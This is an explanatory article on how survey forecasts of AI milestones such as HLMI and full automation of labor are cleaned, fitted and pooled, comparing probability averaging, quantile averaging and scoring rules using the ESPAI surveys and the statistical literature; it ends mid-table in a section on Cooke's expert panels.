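# How trimming, pooling and "never" answers change aggregated forecasts of AI milestones

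## What experts are asked and what a pooled forecast is

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) averaged the answers into a probability curve that reaches 50% in 2047. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) added the same survey's answers about occupations, used medians instead of averages, and reached 50% in 2073.

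A pooled forecast, or aggregate, is a single number or probability curve that an analyst makes by combining many people's forecasts under a stated rule. Economists pool forecasts of inflation this way, and epidemiologists pool forecasts of deaths. Much of the theory comes from fields like these, where outcomes are usually known soon enough to judge the forecasts. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, are harder to check and rely heavily on surveys. As Grace and colleagues point out, nobody has an established method for making such judgements well, so the opinions of people who work on the systems count as evidence alongside trend extrapolation and economic models.

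The tutorial *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives a general formula for a pooled forecast, p_E = C(p, w). Here p is the list of individual forecasts, w is the list of weights given to them, and C can be any function. A plain average is one choice of C and has no special status in the formula.

### The questions

The 2023 survey is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) series, which has two milestones for full human-level performance. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents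 were given the years and estimated the probabilities, while others did the reverse.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), instead asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked for the year, supposing this happens. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 80% and the median year as 2050.

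ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050 don't show that the two groups roughly agree, because the dates refer to different milestones and are different kinds of number. ESPAI's 2047 is a point on an averaged curve, from a question that left respondents free to doubt that the milestone would ever come. LEAP's 2050 is the median answer to a question conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

### Curves, quantiles and a panel of five

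Write T for the year in which a milestone arrives. A forecaster's cumulative curve (CDF), F, gives for each year t the probability that the milestone has arrived by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve cannot fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The quantile F⁻¹(p) is the year in which the curve reaches probability p, so a forecaster's 50% year is the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

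Statisticians also call the 50% year the median of the forecast, which can be confusing because "median" can also mean the middle person in a group. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses both senses, because its aggregate is the median of each forecaster's median prediction, or the middle one of all the forecasters' 50% points.

Some people think a milestone may never arrive. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) allows for this by letting the arrival time T be infinite with positive probability. The cumulative probability curve then levels off below 100%, and the forecast has no finite quantiles above that level. For example, someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance of ever happening can name the years by which its probability reaches 10% and 20%, but there is no year by which it reaches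 50%.

An imaginary panel of five experts will do for worked examples:

| Expert | 50% year | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 0.95 |
| B | 2040 | 0.70 |
| C | 2050 | 0.50 |
| D | 2080 | 0.15 |
| E | never | 0.02 |

E's "never" means that E's curve does not reach 50% at any date, not that E thinks the milestone is impossible. E gives it a 2% chance by 2050. The mean of the five probabilities is 0.46, and the median is 0.50, which is C's answer.

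### Two directions, and the rules

The two columns of the panel correspond to the two ways of combining curves. Draw all five on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. An analyst can pick a year, go up the vertical line at that year, and combine the five probabilities found there. That is the right-hand column. Or the analyst can pick a probability level, go across the horizontal line at that level, and combine the years, which is the middle column. Repeating either operation, for every year or for every level, produces a whole pooled curve. For k experts and plain averages, Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, write the two operations as

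F_V(t) = (1/k) Σ F_i(t)  (vertical)

F_H⁻¹(p) = (1/k) Σ F_i⁻¹(p)  (horizontal)

Averaging probabilities and averaging years generally give different results. When every forecast has a finite mean, the two pooled curves have the same mean but usually not the same spread, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. A more basic problem with averaging years is that some experts may not give one. The analyst can average the panel's five probabilities for 2050, but at 50% has four years and a "never" from E, and must decide how to treat the "never" before taking an average.

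Most of the rules in use are variations on these two operations:

| Rule | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Probability averaging (linear pool) | At each year, takes the mean of the experts' probabilities |
| Quantile averaging | At each probability level, takes the mean of the experts' years |
| Median pool | At each year, takes the middle expert's probability |
| Exterior trimming | Drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, then averages the rest |
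| Interior trimming | Drops a fixed share of the middle answers, then averages the rest |
| Winsorizing | Replaces answers beyond a limit with the limit itself, then combines them |
| Log-odds averaging | Averages ln(p/(1−p)) and converts back, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds |
| Extremizing | Multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, pushing the probability away from 50% |

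Some of these methods overlap. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the median as the most extreme exterior trim, since it discards everything except the center. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line, at an angle between the vertical and the horizontal. An analyst can also give the experts unequal weights, or report a conditional median, which is the 50% year assuming the milestone happens before some horizon.

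### Two things a pooled forecast can be for

The choice among these rules depends on the purpose of pooling. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish two grounds for defending a pooled opinion. The procedural ground is that it represents the individual opinions fairly, and the epistemic ground is that it reflects the evidence and tracks the truth.

They use the example of a climate panel whose three members put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Equal weights give a pooled forecast of 0.5. If the first expert is much the best judge, someone reporting what the panel thinks may still have to weight the members equally, but someone who wants to know about the temperature should lean toward 0.3. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, lower the pooled forecast to 0.42.

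Reporting experts' opinions faithfully and forecasting accurately can require different forecasts even when the experts agree. If two experts both say 70%, the only faithful report of their opinion is 70%. But if both started from even odds and each reached 70% on evidence the other has never seen, the combined evidence may well support a higher figure, and someone aiming for accuracy would want to report it. Dietrich and List find it compelling on procedural grounds that a unanimous opinion should become the group's opinion, but warn that the same principle may be a problem on epistemic grounds.

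A second principle is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that same event. With more than two possible states of the world, the only rules that satisfy both principles are weighted averages of probabilities, a theorem that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. This is a principled reason to use the linear pool as a fair representation of opinion. For tracking the truth, Dietrich and List favor geometric averaging when the experts share their information and multiplying probabilities when each has private information.

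A pooled forecast can also hide disagreement among experts. In the five-expert panel, A is nearly sure the milestone will arrive by 2050, C thinks the chance is about even, and E nearly rules it out. A reader who sees only the panel's mean of 0.46, or only its median of 0.50, will suppose that they all think the chance is about even. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing the range of the middle half of respondents next to any pooled curve. In the merged ESPAI data, that range for full automation by 2048 runs from 1% to 60%.

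ESPAI's headline dates can be used to describe opinion among published AI researchers, which requires a representative sample and a fair rule for combining answers. They can also be used as forecasts, in which case they need to be accurate as well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research with no known skill at forecasting, and that the answers shift a lot with the wording of the question. They also observe that averages of many noisy predictions have turned out fairly accurate in other settings. Testing whether that holds here requires some way of measuring accuracy.

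### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. For forecasts given as curves over years, about a tenth of milestones should arrive before the forecaster's 10% year, half before the 50% year, and so on. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. By their standard, a good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

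One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and forecasts the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. Another never learns μ and issues the same forecast in every round, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass the usual calibration check, in which outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Only the greater width of the second forecaster's forecasts shows that this forecaster knows nothing about any particular round.

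Judging calibration also requires a series of events. HLMI will arrive at most once, so its arrival date alone cannot show whether the experts' curves for it were calibrated. ESPAI's 39 narrower tasks provide more events to check forecasts against.

A scoring rule rolls calibration and sharpness into one number for each forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat a score as a penalty, so lower is better, and call it proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating true beliefs. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common proper scores are

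Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

(Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score, so published figures are not always on the same scale.)

Expert B believes the chance by 2050 is 0.70. If B reports 0.70, B expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.90 raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and reporting 0.50 also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports r has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (r − q)², which is lowest when r equals q. By contrast, B can lower the expected absolute error, |p − y|, by exaggerating, because reporting 0.70 gives 0.42 and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

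Different proper scores can still give different results. If the milestone does arrive by 2050, D's forecast of 0.15 gets a Brier score of 0.72 and a log score of 1.90, while E's 0.02 gets 0.96 and 3.91. E's Brier score is a third worse than D's, but its log score is about twice as bad. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecast of zero for something that then happens gets an infinite score. Waghmare and Ziegel add that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however many outcomes are collected. Whether one pooling rule is found to be "more accurate" than another therefore depends partly on the score used.

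The usual score for a whole curve is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which sums the Brier score for "has it happened by year t?" over all t. Computing it requires knowing when the milestone arrived, and many AI milestones have not arrived yet. Scoring only those that have can favour forecasters who predict too early, as Taggart and colleagues show with simulated product failures. One simulated forecaster has the correct distribution for every product's failure time, and another has the same information but systematically predicts failure too early. On the roughly 21% of products that failed within four months, the early forecaster gets the better average CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315. When all products are included and the score compares the curves only up to a six-month cutoff, the correct forecaster does better, 0.232 against 0.275.

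Judging AI forecasters only on milestones already reached would be the same mistake, and would make those who gave early dates look more accurate than they are. Scoring forecasts with a cutoff at the present avoids this. The cutoff works for curves and for quantiles such as the 50% year, but not for a forecaster's mean date, because two forecasts can agree on every year up to the cutoff and still have different means if they differ on later years.

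## Turning survey answers into probability curves

ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI is based on 1,714 sets of three numbers that AI researchers typed into text boxes. AI Impacts later built a probability curve for each respondent, which the respondent never saw, and averaged the curves.

### The sample and the questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered each person $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Researchers in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Since the average weights every respondent equally, the lower response rate in Asia probably makes the pooled date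 slightly too late.

Nobody saw every question. The survey software assigned questions at random, which produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI, 774 on FAOL and around 250 on each of the 39 narrower tasks. It also split respondents evenly between two formats and kept each person in the same format throughout. Under fixed probabilities, people said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Under fixed years, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last horizon is 40 years. This was a mistake in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

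### Cleaning

Some respondents gave probabilities that fall over time, which a cumulative curve cannot do. Someone who gives 30%, 50% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years has probably misread the question as asking about three separate periods, since the numbers add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers with falling probabilities.

An answer of 20%, 30% and 50% is harder to judge. It also adds up to 100%, but the probabilities rise, so it could be a real cumulative forecast. The team removed such answers only when the same person had given falling probabilities on another question, which excluded another 117. They also dropped 568 incomplete answers and 116 that lacked a numeric year or probability. If no answer was removed for more than one reason, the removals total just under 8% of the 17,793 answers on milestones.

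Some respondents entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. The team treated any entry between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, so "2033" became 10 years. This must nearly always be right, but a genuine answer of 2,500 years would have been recorded as 477. The team kept "never" answers and recorded them as a very large number of years.

### Three points and two parameters

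Some respondents give the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, while others give the probability that it happens within 20 years. An analyst can combine these answers only by estimating the rest of each person's curve. If everyone had answered the same question in the same format, the analyst could work from the raw answers instead, and Adamczewski thinks that may be preferable where it is possible.

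Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It starts at zero, has a long right tail, and has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. Changing θ stretches the whole curve along the time axis. Changing k alters the ratios between its quantiles, such as how many times further away the 50% year is than the 10% year.

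Two parameters are enough to match two points, but usually not three. If a respondent says 10% in 10 years and 50% in 20 years, the 50% date is twice as far away as the 10% date, and only a shape of about 4.5 gives that ratio. Putting the 50% point at 20 years then determines θ. With both parameters fixed, the curve reaches 90% at about 35 years, whatever the respondent said about 90%.

If the respondent said 150 years, no gamma curve would pass through all three points, so the analyst would need a rule for choosing among imperfect fits. ESPAI used the gamma curve that minimized the sum of squared errors in probability, Σ(pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for year tᵢ. The table compares two gamma curves with a curve that matches every point. The last column shows the extra penalty under log loss, another rule for choosing a curve.

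| Curve | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 150 | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma matching years 10 and 20 | 10% | 50% | over 99.99% | 0.01 | 1.83 |
| Gamma matching years 20 and 150 | 38% | 50% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Curve through all three points | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing squared error selects the gamma curve that misses the respondent's answer for year 150. A curve can overshoot the stated 90% by at most ten percentage points, so overshooting adds at most 0.01 to the squared error.

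Adamczewski found this in the real data. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted gamma gave 99.98%. This raised the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. He judged the typical fit acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

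He recommends log loss instead, which for each point is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. This is the expected log score of someone who believes p and reports q, so it is lowest when q equals p and has no upper limit. Moving a stated 90% to 99.98% adds 0.53 to the loss, while moving a stated 50% to 60% adds 0.02. Squared error treats the two misses as equally bad.

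A gamma curve fitted with log loss still can't match three arbitrary points, but it avoids missing one of them so badly. Adamczewski prefers to drop the gamma and interpolate a smooth curve through all three points. The "flexible distributions" he uses for this are proprietary, although he has published the fitted curves. These match every point the respondent gave, but their shape between the points and beyond the last one is still the analyst's guess.

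### Why the pooled curve barely moves

The choice of loss function and curve family has little effect on the aggregate. Adamczewski switched from squared error to log loss and saw hardly any change in the pooled curve. Replacing the gamma distribution with flexible curves or other standard families, such as the Weibull, had only slightly more effect.

He finds this somewhat surprising, because the errors in the fits look systematic. His partial explanation is that most of the fits were already acceptable. When he plotted the gaps between stated and fitted probabilities, several of the plots were clearly lopsided, but in most of them about 80% of the gaps were close to zero. He says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

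A 777-fold error in the odds changes that person's probability by only ten percentage points, which is the change that matters when probabilities are averaged. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the mean for that year would rise by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 points. ESPAI's HLMI curve rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, which is about two points a year before 2047 and half a point a year after it. An error of 1.5 points would therefore move the 50% date by roughly one to three years. The real effect should be smaller, because the bad fits are wrong in different years and some err in the other direction.

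The gamma also happens to fit the median answers closely. Under fixed probabilities, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve that matches the first two reaches 90% after 52 or 53 years.

This reassurance applies only to averages and medians of probabilities. A rule that averages log-odds would reflect the full factor of 777, so how the curves fit in the tails matters much more under such a rule.

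### The same milestone in two formats

The wording of the questions matters far more than the shape of the curves. The pooled curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among the 875 people who answered under fixed probabilities, and after 34 years, in 2057, among the 837 who answered under fixed years. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a format, the two groups should differ only by chance, so the format must account for nearly all of the gap.

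The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions produced different answers even before anyone fitted a curve. The median respondent under fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years, while the median respondent under fixed years gave it a 30% chance in 20 years and 50% in 40. The answers on retail sales show the same pattern. The median respondent under fixed years gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, while about 85% of respondents under fixed probabilities gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier.

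Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say in their preprint that they don't know which format is more accurate, and that they combined the two with equal weight.

That is a pooling decision, and AI Impacts made it when it designed the survey. If w is the share of respondents who get fixed probabilities, the published curve is

F(t) = w × F_probabilities(t) + (1 − w) × F_years(t)

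With w, the weight on the fixed-probabilities answers, at 51%, the 50% point falls 24 years out, in 2047. It would fall in 2040 if w were 100% and in 2057 if w were 0%. If AI Impacts had sent the fixed-probabilities version to three-quarters of its respondents, the headline date would have been earlier even with no change in the researchers' views.

Equal weights are a sensible choice when you don't know which format is better, but they don't cancel the bias unless the two formats err by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the fixed-years format is close to the truth and the fixed-probabilities format is badly off, the mixture is worse than fixed years alone. Mixing also widens the pooled curve, and readers may mistake the extra width for uncertainty about AI when some of it comes from the questionnaire.

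The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop can still be real, since both surveys used both formats. But the gap limits how precisely we can tell when these researchers expect HLMI.

### Tasks and occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger again:

| Pooled 2023 answers | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance | Date |
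|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| HLMI, both formats | 24 | 2047 |
| FAOL, both formats | 93 | 2116 |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL doesn't depend on curve fitting or on the question format. Under fixed probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70. Under fixed years, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the FAOL date was also more than 60 years later than the HLMI date.

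The two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close, and that they don't know what explains the gap.

The preprint lists some possible reasons why the FAOL estimates are later than the HLMI estimates. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. People may also picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may take FAOL to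 require that employers adopt the machines, contrary to the question's wording. The last misreading also appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, which describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment.

Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and FAOL results. He thinks they can be treated as two framings of one question, and that readers will remember only one number whatever the survey publishes. In practice that number is the HLMI date. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six reported only the HLMI result, one reported both, and the rest reported neither. He also points out that AI Impacts already combines answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, so anyone who objects on principle to merging across framings should also object to its HLMI date of 2047.

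He merges them by pooling the answers to both questions. HLMI answers would otherwise make up 69% of the pool, so he resamples the FAOL answers until the two questions have equal weight. Counting each FAOL answer about 2.2 times would do the same without the randomness. His date of 2073 comes from this merged pool.

One argument against pooling HLMI and FAOL is that respondents may have had different events in mind. The two formats ask about one milestone with one definition, but HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, assumptions and preceding questions. If many people took FAOL to include adoption, then 2073 blends the date when machines could do all the work with the date when they will be doing it, and forecasts neither. Equal weights are also harder to defend here, because working through concrete jobs may make people more realistic, which would favor FAOL, but respondents may also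 have misread FAOL, which would favor HLMI. A single date also hides the inconsistency between the answers, which is some of the best evidence on how far to trust them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists inconsistency across framings first among its serious limitations.

Adamczewski accepts part of this. He has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, wants the separate results to remain available, and concedes that purists might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable. He is right that quoting 2047 alone is worse than quoting 2073, because it implicitly gives FAOL zero weight. But the two separate dates are more informative than the merged one, and anyone who publishes the merged date should publish the weights with it.

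### Checks a reader can run

Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, and Adamczewski's code is public as *espai* under the username tadamcz. The code has settings for the milestone, question format, family of curves and loss function, so most of these checks need only a few changes.

A reanalysis can start with the incoherent answers, counting the removals separately for each milestone and format. If one format loses more people than the other, the cleaning has changed the weights. The next step is to try repairing answers instead of deleting them. The respondent who gave 30%, 50% and 20% probably meant separate periods, and adding these up gives a usable curve of 30%, 80% and 100%. If restoring the repaired answers moves the pooled date much, the cleaning rule matters more than its place in an appendix suggests. Small mismatches in the counts are not a concern, since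 the published paper itself reports 206 people with falling probabilities in one place and 196 in another.

To find bad fits, an analyst can convert each person's three stated probabilities and the matching probabilities on the fitted curve to odds, then compare them. Adamczewski regards even a twofold difference in the odds as substantial. The analyst can then refit the worst cases with log loss or interpolation and check the pooled 10% and 90% years as well as the 50% year, because the poor fits are wrong at the ends of the curve.

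Finally, any result is worth recomputing within each format. The raw medians show that the gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both. The drop in dates between 2022 and 2023 is less secure, because Grace and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the fixed-probabilities answers. After trimming extreme answers in that format, they found that the average 50% date had moved about 12 years closer for HLMI (confidence interval 8 to 17 years) and about 38 years closer for FAOL (13 to 62 years). For fixed years, they note that the 2023 figure of 34 years for HLMI is below the 37 years that both formats together gave in 2022, but this compares one format with a mixture of two. It would be cleaner to compare the fixed-years answers from both surveys.

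## Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every expert has a curve, the analyst has to choose whether to average the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Suppose two experts give normal distributions for the year a milestone arrives, the first centered on 2040 and the second on 2060, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. The first expert is almost sure that the milestone will arrive before 2050, and the second is almost sure that it will arrive later.

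Probability averaging, or the linear pool, averages the two experts' probabilities at each year, while quantile averaging averages their years at each probability level. The linear pool reaches 10% when the average of the two curves is 0.10. The second expert gives almost no chance that early, so the first has to supply 20%, which happens in 2036. Under quantile averaging, the analyst takes the two experts' own 10% years, 2033.6 and 2053.6, and averages them to get 2043.6. Repeating this for other years and levels gives two very different forecasts:

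| | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 50% year | 2050 | 2050 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 years | 5 years |
| 80% interval | 2036–2064 | 2044–2056 |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 25% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival within two years of 2050 | 5% | 31% |

The quantile average is a normal distribution centered on 2050, and it puts most of its probability on dates that both experts thought unlikely. Each expert gives a 5% chance that the milestone arrives within two years of 2050, but the quantile average gives 31%. The linear pool averages the two experts' probabilities, so it also gives 5%.

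The linear pool's density has two peaks, near 2040 and 2060, and its 50% year falls in the dip between them. Publishing only the 50% year hides the difference between the two rules, because both give 2050, a date that neither expert finds likely. The rules give different chances of early or late arrival. A government preparing for the milestone by 2040 would see a 25% chance under the linear pool and a 2% chance if the years were averaged.

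### Where the extra width comes from

Drawing a random year from the linear pool takes two steps. First pick an expert at random, then draw a year from that expert's distribution. Write μ_i and σ_i for the mean and standard deviation of expert i's forecast, and μ̄ for the average of the means. For expert i, the expected value of T² is σ_i² + μ_i². Averaging this over the k experts and subtracting μ̄² gives the variance of the pool:

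Var_V = (1/k) Σ σ_i² + (1/k) Σ (μ_i − μ̄)²

The first term is the mean of the experts' variances and the second is the variance of their means. In the example these are 25 and 100, so the pool has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2 years. Most of the pool's variance therefore comes from disagreement between the experts.

Drawing from the quantile average works differently. Pick a percentile U at random, look up the year that each expert gives at that percentile, and average the years. The variance is

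Var_H = (1/k²) Σ_i Σ_j Cov(F_i⁻¹(U), F_j⁻¹(U))

Moving one expert's whole curve a century later adds 100 to each of that expert's years and leaves the covariances unchanged. The pooled forecast therefore has the same standard deviation, 5 years, whether the experts say 2040 and 2060 or 2040 and 2140.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the quantile average's standard deviation is at most the average of the experts' standard deviations. The two are equal when all the curves have the same shape, as normal curves do. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) combines the results for the two methods, showing that the experts' average variance is at least the quantile average's variance and at most the linear pool's.

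Howerton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rule assumes about disagreement. The linear pool treats the experts' forecasts as alternative possible futures, so the combined forecast should include their disagreement as real uncertainty. Quantile averaging assumes that each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, which makes disagreement sampling error that should cancel out. They advise epidemiologists who must choose a rule before any outcomes are available to test it to pick the one whose assumption is more plausible. Forecasters of AI timelines usually have to choose without outcomes too.

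### Why calibrated experts make an underconfident pool

The main theoretical complaint about the linear pool is that it is too wide even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. Hora proved a version of this in 2004, and Ranjan and Gneiting proved another for yes-or-no events in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan generalized both results with a short proof in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

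If an expert is calibrated, the percentiles at which outcomes fall in that expert's forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, so their variance is 1/12. An outcome's percentile in the linear pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' forecasts. For example, if a milestone arrives at the 20th percentile of one forecast and the 60th percentile of another, it arrives at the 40th percentile of an equal-weight pool. Unless calibrated experts' percentiles always move together, averaging them reduces the variance below 1/12. Outcomes therefore land near the middle of the pooled forecast too often and in its tails too rarely.

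An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose everyone knows that a milestone's arrival date is 2050 plus two independent shifts, say from hardware and from algorithms, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. One expert learns the hardware shift and the other the algorithmic one. Each gives a normal forecast centered on 2050 plus the shift they know, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Both experts are calibrated, but over many such milestones the linear pool's 80% interval would contain the arrival date 96% of the time.

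The quantile average's 80% interval would contain it 93% of the time, so quantile averaging is also underconfident here, though less so. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that under mild conditions, averaging the quantiles of fully calibrated forecasts fails to give a calibrated forecast.

The same case weakens the objection that quantile averaging favors dates nobody believed in, because when experts hold different pieces of the evidence, the true date can easily fall between their forecasts. Suppose the two experts say 2040 and 2060. Hardware is then bringing the milestone forward by ten years and algorithms are delaying it by ten, so it will arrive in exactly 2050. Both experts thought that date unlikely, although both reasoned correctly from what they knew.

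The best combined forecast can also lie outside the experts' range. Suppose two experts start from 2050, and each finds a different reason to expect the milestone five years earlier. Both say 2045, but if both reasons are right, the milestone will arrive in 2040. Averaging either their probabilities or their years gives 2045. Extremizing is an attempt to correct for this.

Krüger also calculates how underconfident the linear pool is under a family of proper scores that includes the Brier score and the CRPS. Let D be the disagreement among the experts, measured in the units of the score. Disagreement widens the pool, so the error implied by the pool's distribution is D higher than the average expert's, while its actual error is D lower. If the experts' stated uncertainty is right on average, the pool's implied error is therefore 2D higher than its actual error.

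For the Brier score, D is the variance of the experts' probabilities. The five-expert panel's probabilities for 2050 have a variance of 0.118. If the milestone arrives by then, the experts' average Brier score is 0.405 and the pool's is 0.287. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.333 and 0.215. Either way, the pool's score is better by the variance, 0.118. This is why the linear pool can have the wrong width and still forecast well.

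In one of Krüger's simulations, three equally skilled forecasters each know one of three independent components of an outcome, which also includes unpredictable noise. The pooled forecasts imply an average squared error of 4.17 under probability averaging and 3.5 under quantile averaging. The actual squared error is 2.83 for both, because both have the same mean. On the CRPS, where lower is better, quantile averaging scores 0.95, probability averaging 0.96 and a single forecaster 1.05. Someone who knew all three components would score 0.68. In this simulation, the choice between the two averaging methods matters much less than whether the forecasters share their evidence.

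### The case for averaging quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) give the best-known defense of quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They tested both rules on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging was more accurate when the linear pool was underconfident, as the theory suggests, but also when the linear pool was overconfident.

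That second result is surprising because the quantile average is even narrower and should do worse. Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the forecast. When the experts' curves all belong to one family, such as the normal, the quantile average does too, and it keeps a single peak. The linear pool can have several peaks or a flat top. If outcomes cluster around one central value, a forecast with the right shape can score better even though its variance is too low.

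Taylor and Meng prove that the CRPS of quantile averaging is never worse than the average of the experts' own scores. The same is true of the linear pool, so an analyst who chooses the less accurate of the two methods still does at least as well, on average, as someone who picks an expert at random.

Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices that found probability averaging more accurate and one that found quantile averaging more accurate. A study of wave heights found little difference between the two. None of these forecasts resembles a forecast of HLMI, because economists and electricity traders forecast over short horizons and soon see the outcomes, so they have many chances to learn how wide their forecasts should be.

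### Cooke's 49 expert panels

Cooke's evidence comes from people with less of that feedback. He used 49 studies from a Delft University of Technology database, all carried out since 2006, in which experts judged uncertain quantities in their own fields. The topics included ice sheets, invasive fish, volcanic eruptions and political violence. The 530 experts also answered 580 calibration questions, for which the true values were known, so their stated ranges could be checked.

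Cooke tested whether each expert's stated percentiles were calibrated. "Statistical accuracy" is the p-value of this test, so a low value means a calibrated expert would rarely do so badly. Only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) passed at the usual 5% level.

He then compared three ways of combining the experts' distributions in each study, which were equal-weight quantile averaging, equal-weight probability averaging and performance weighting. Performance weighting also averages probabilities, but gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. Their scores depend on both statistical accuracy and informativeness, a measure of how concentrated their distributions are.

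| | Quantile averaging | Equal-weight probability averaging | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies rejected at the 5% level | 28 | 2 | 3 |
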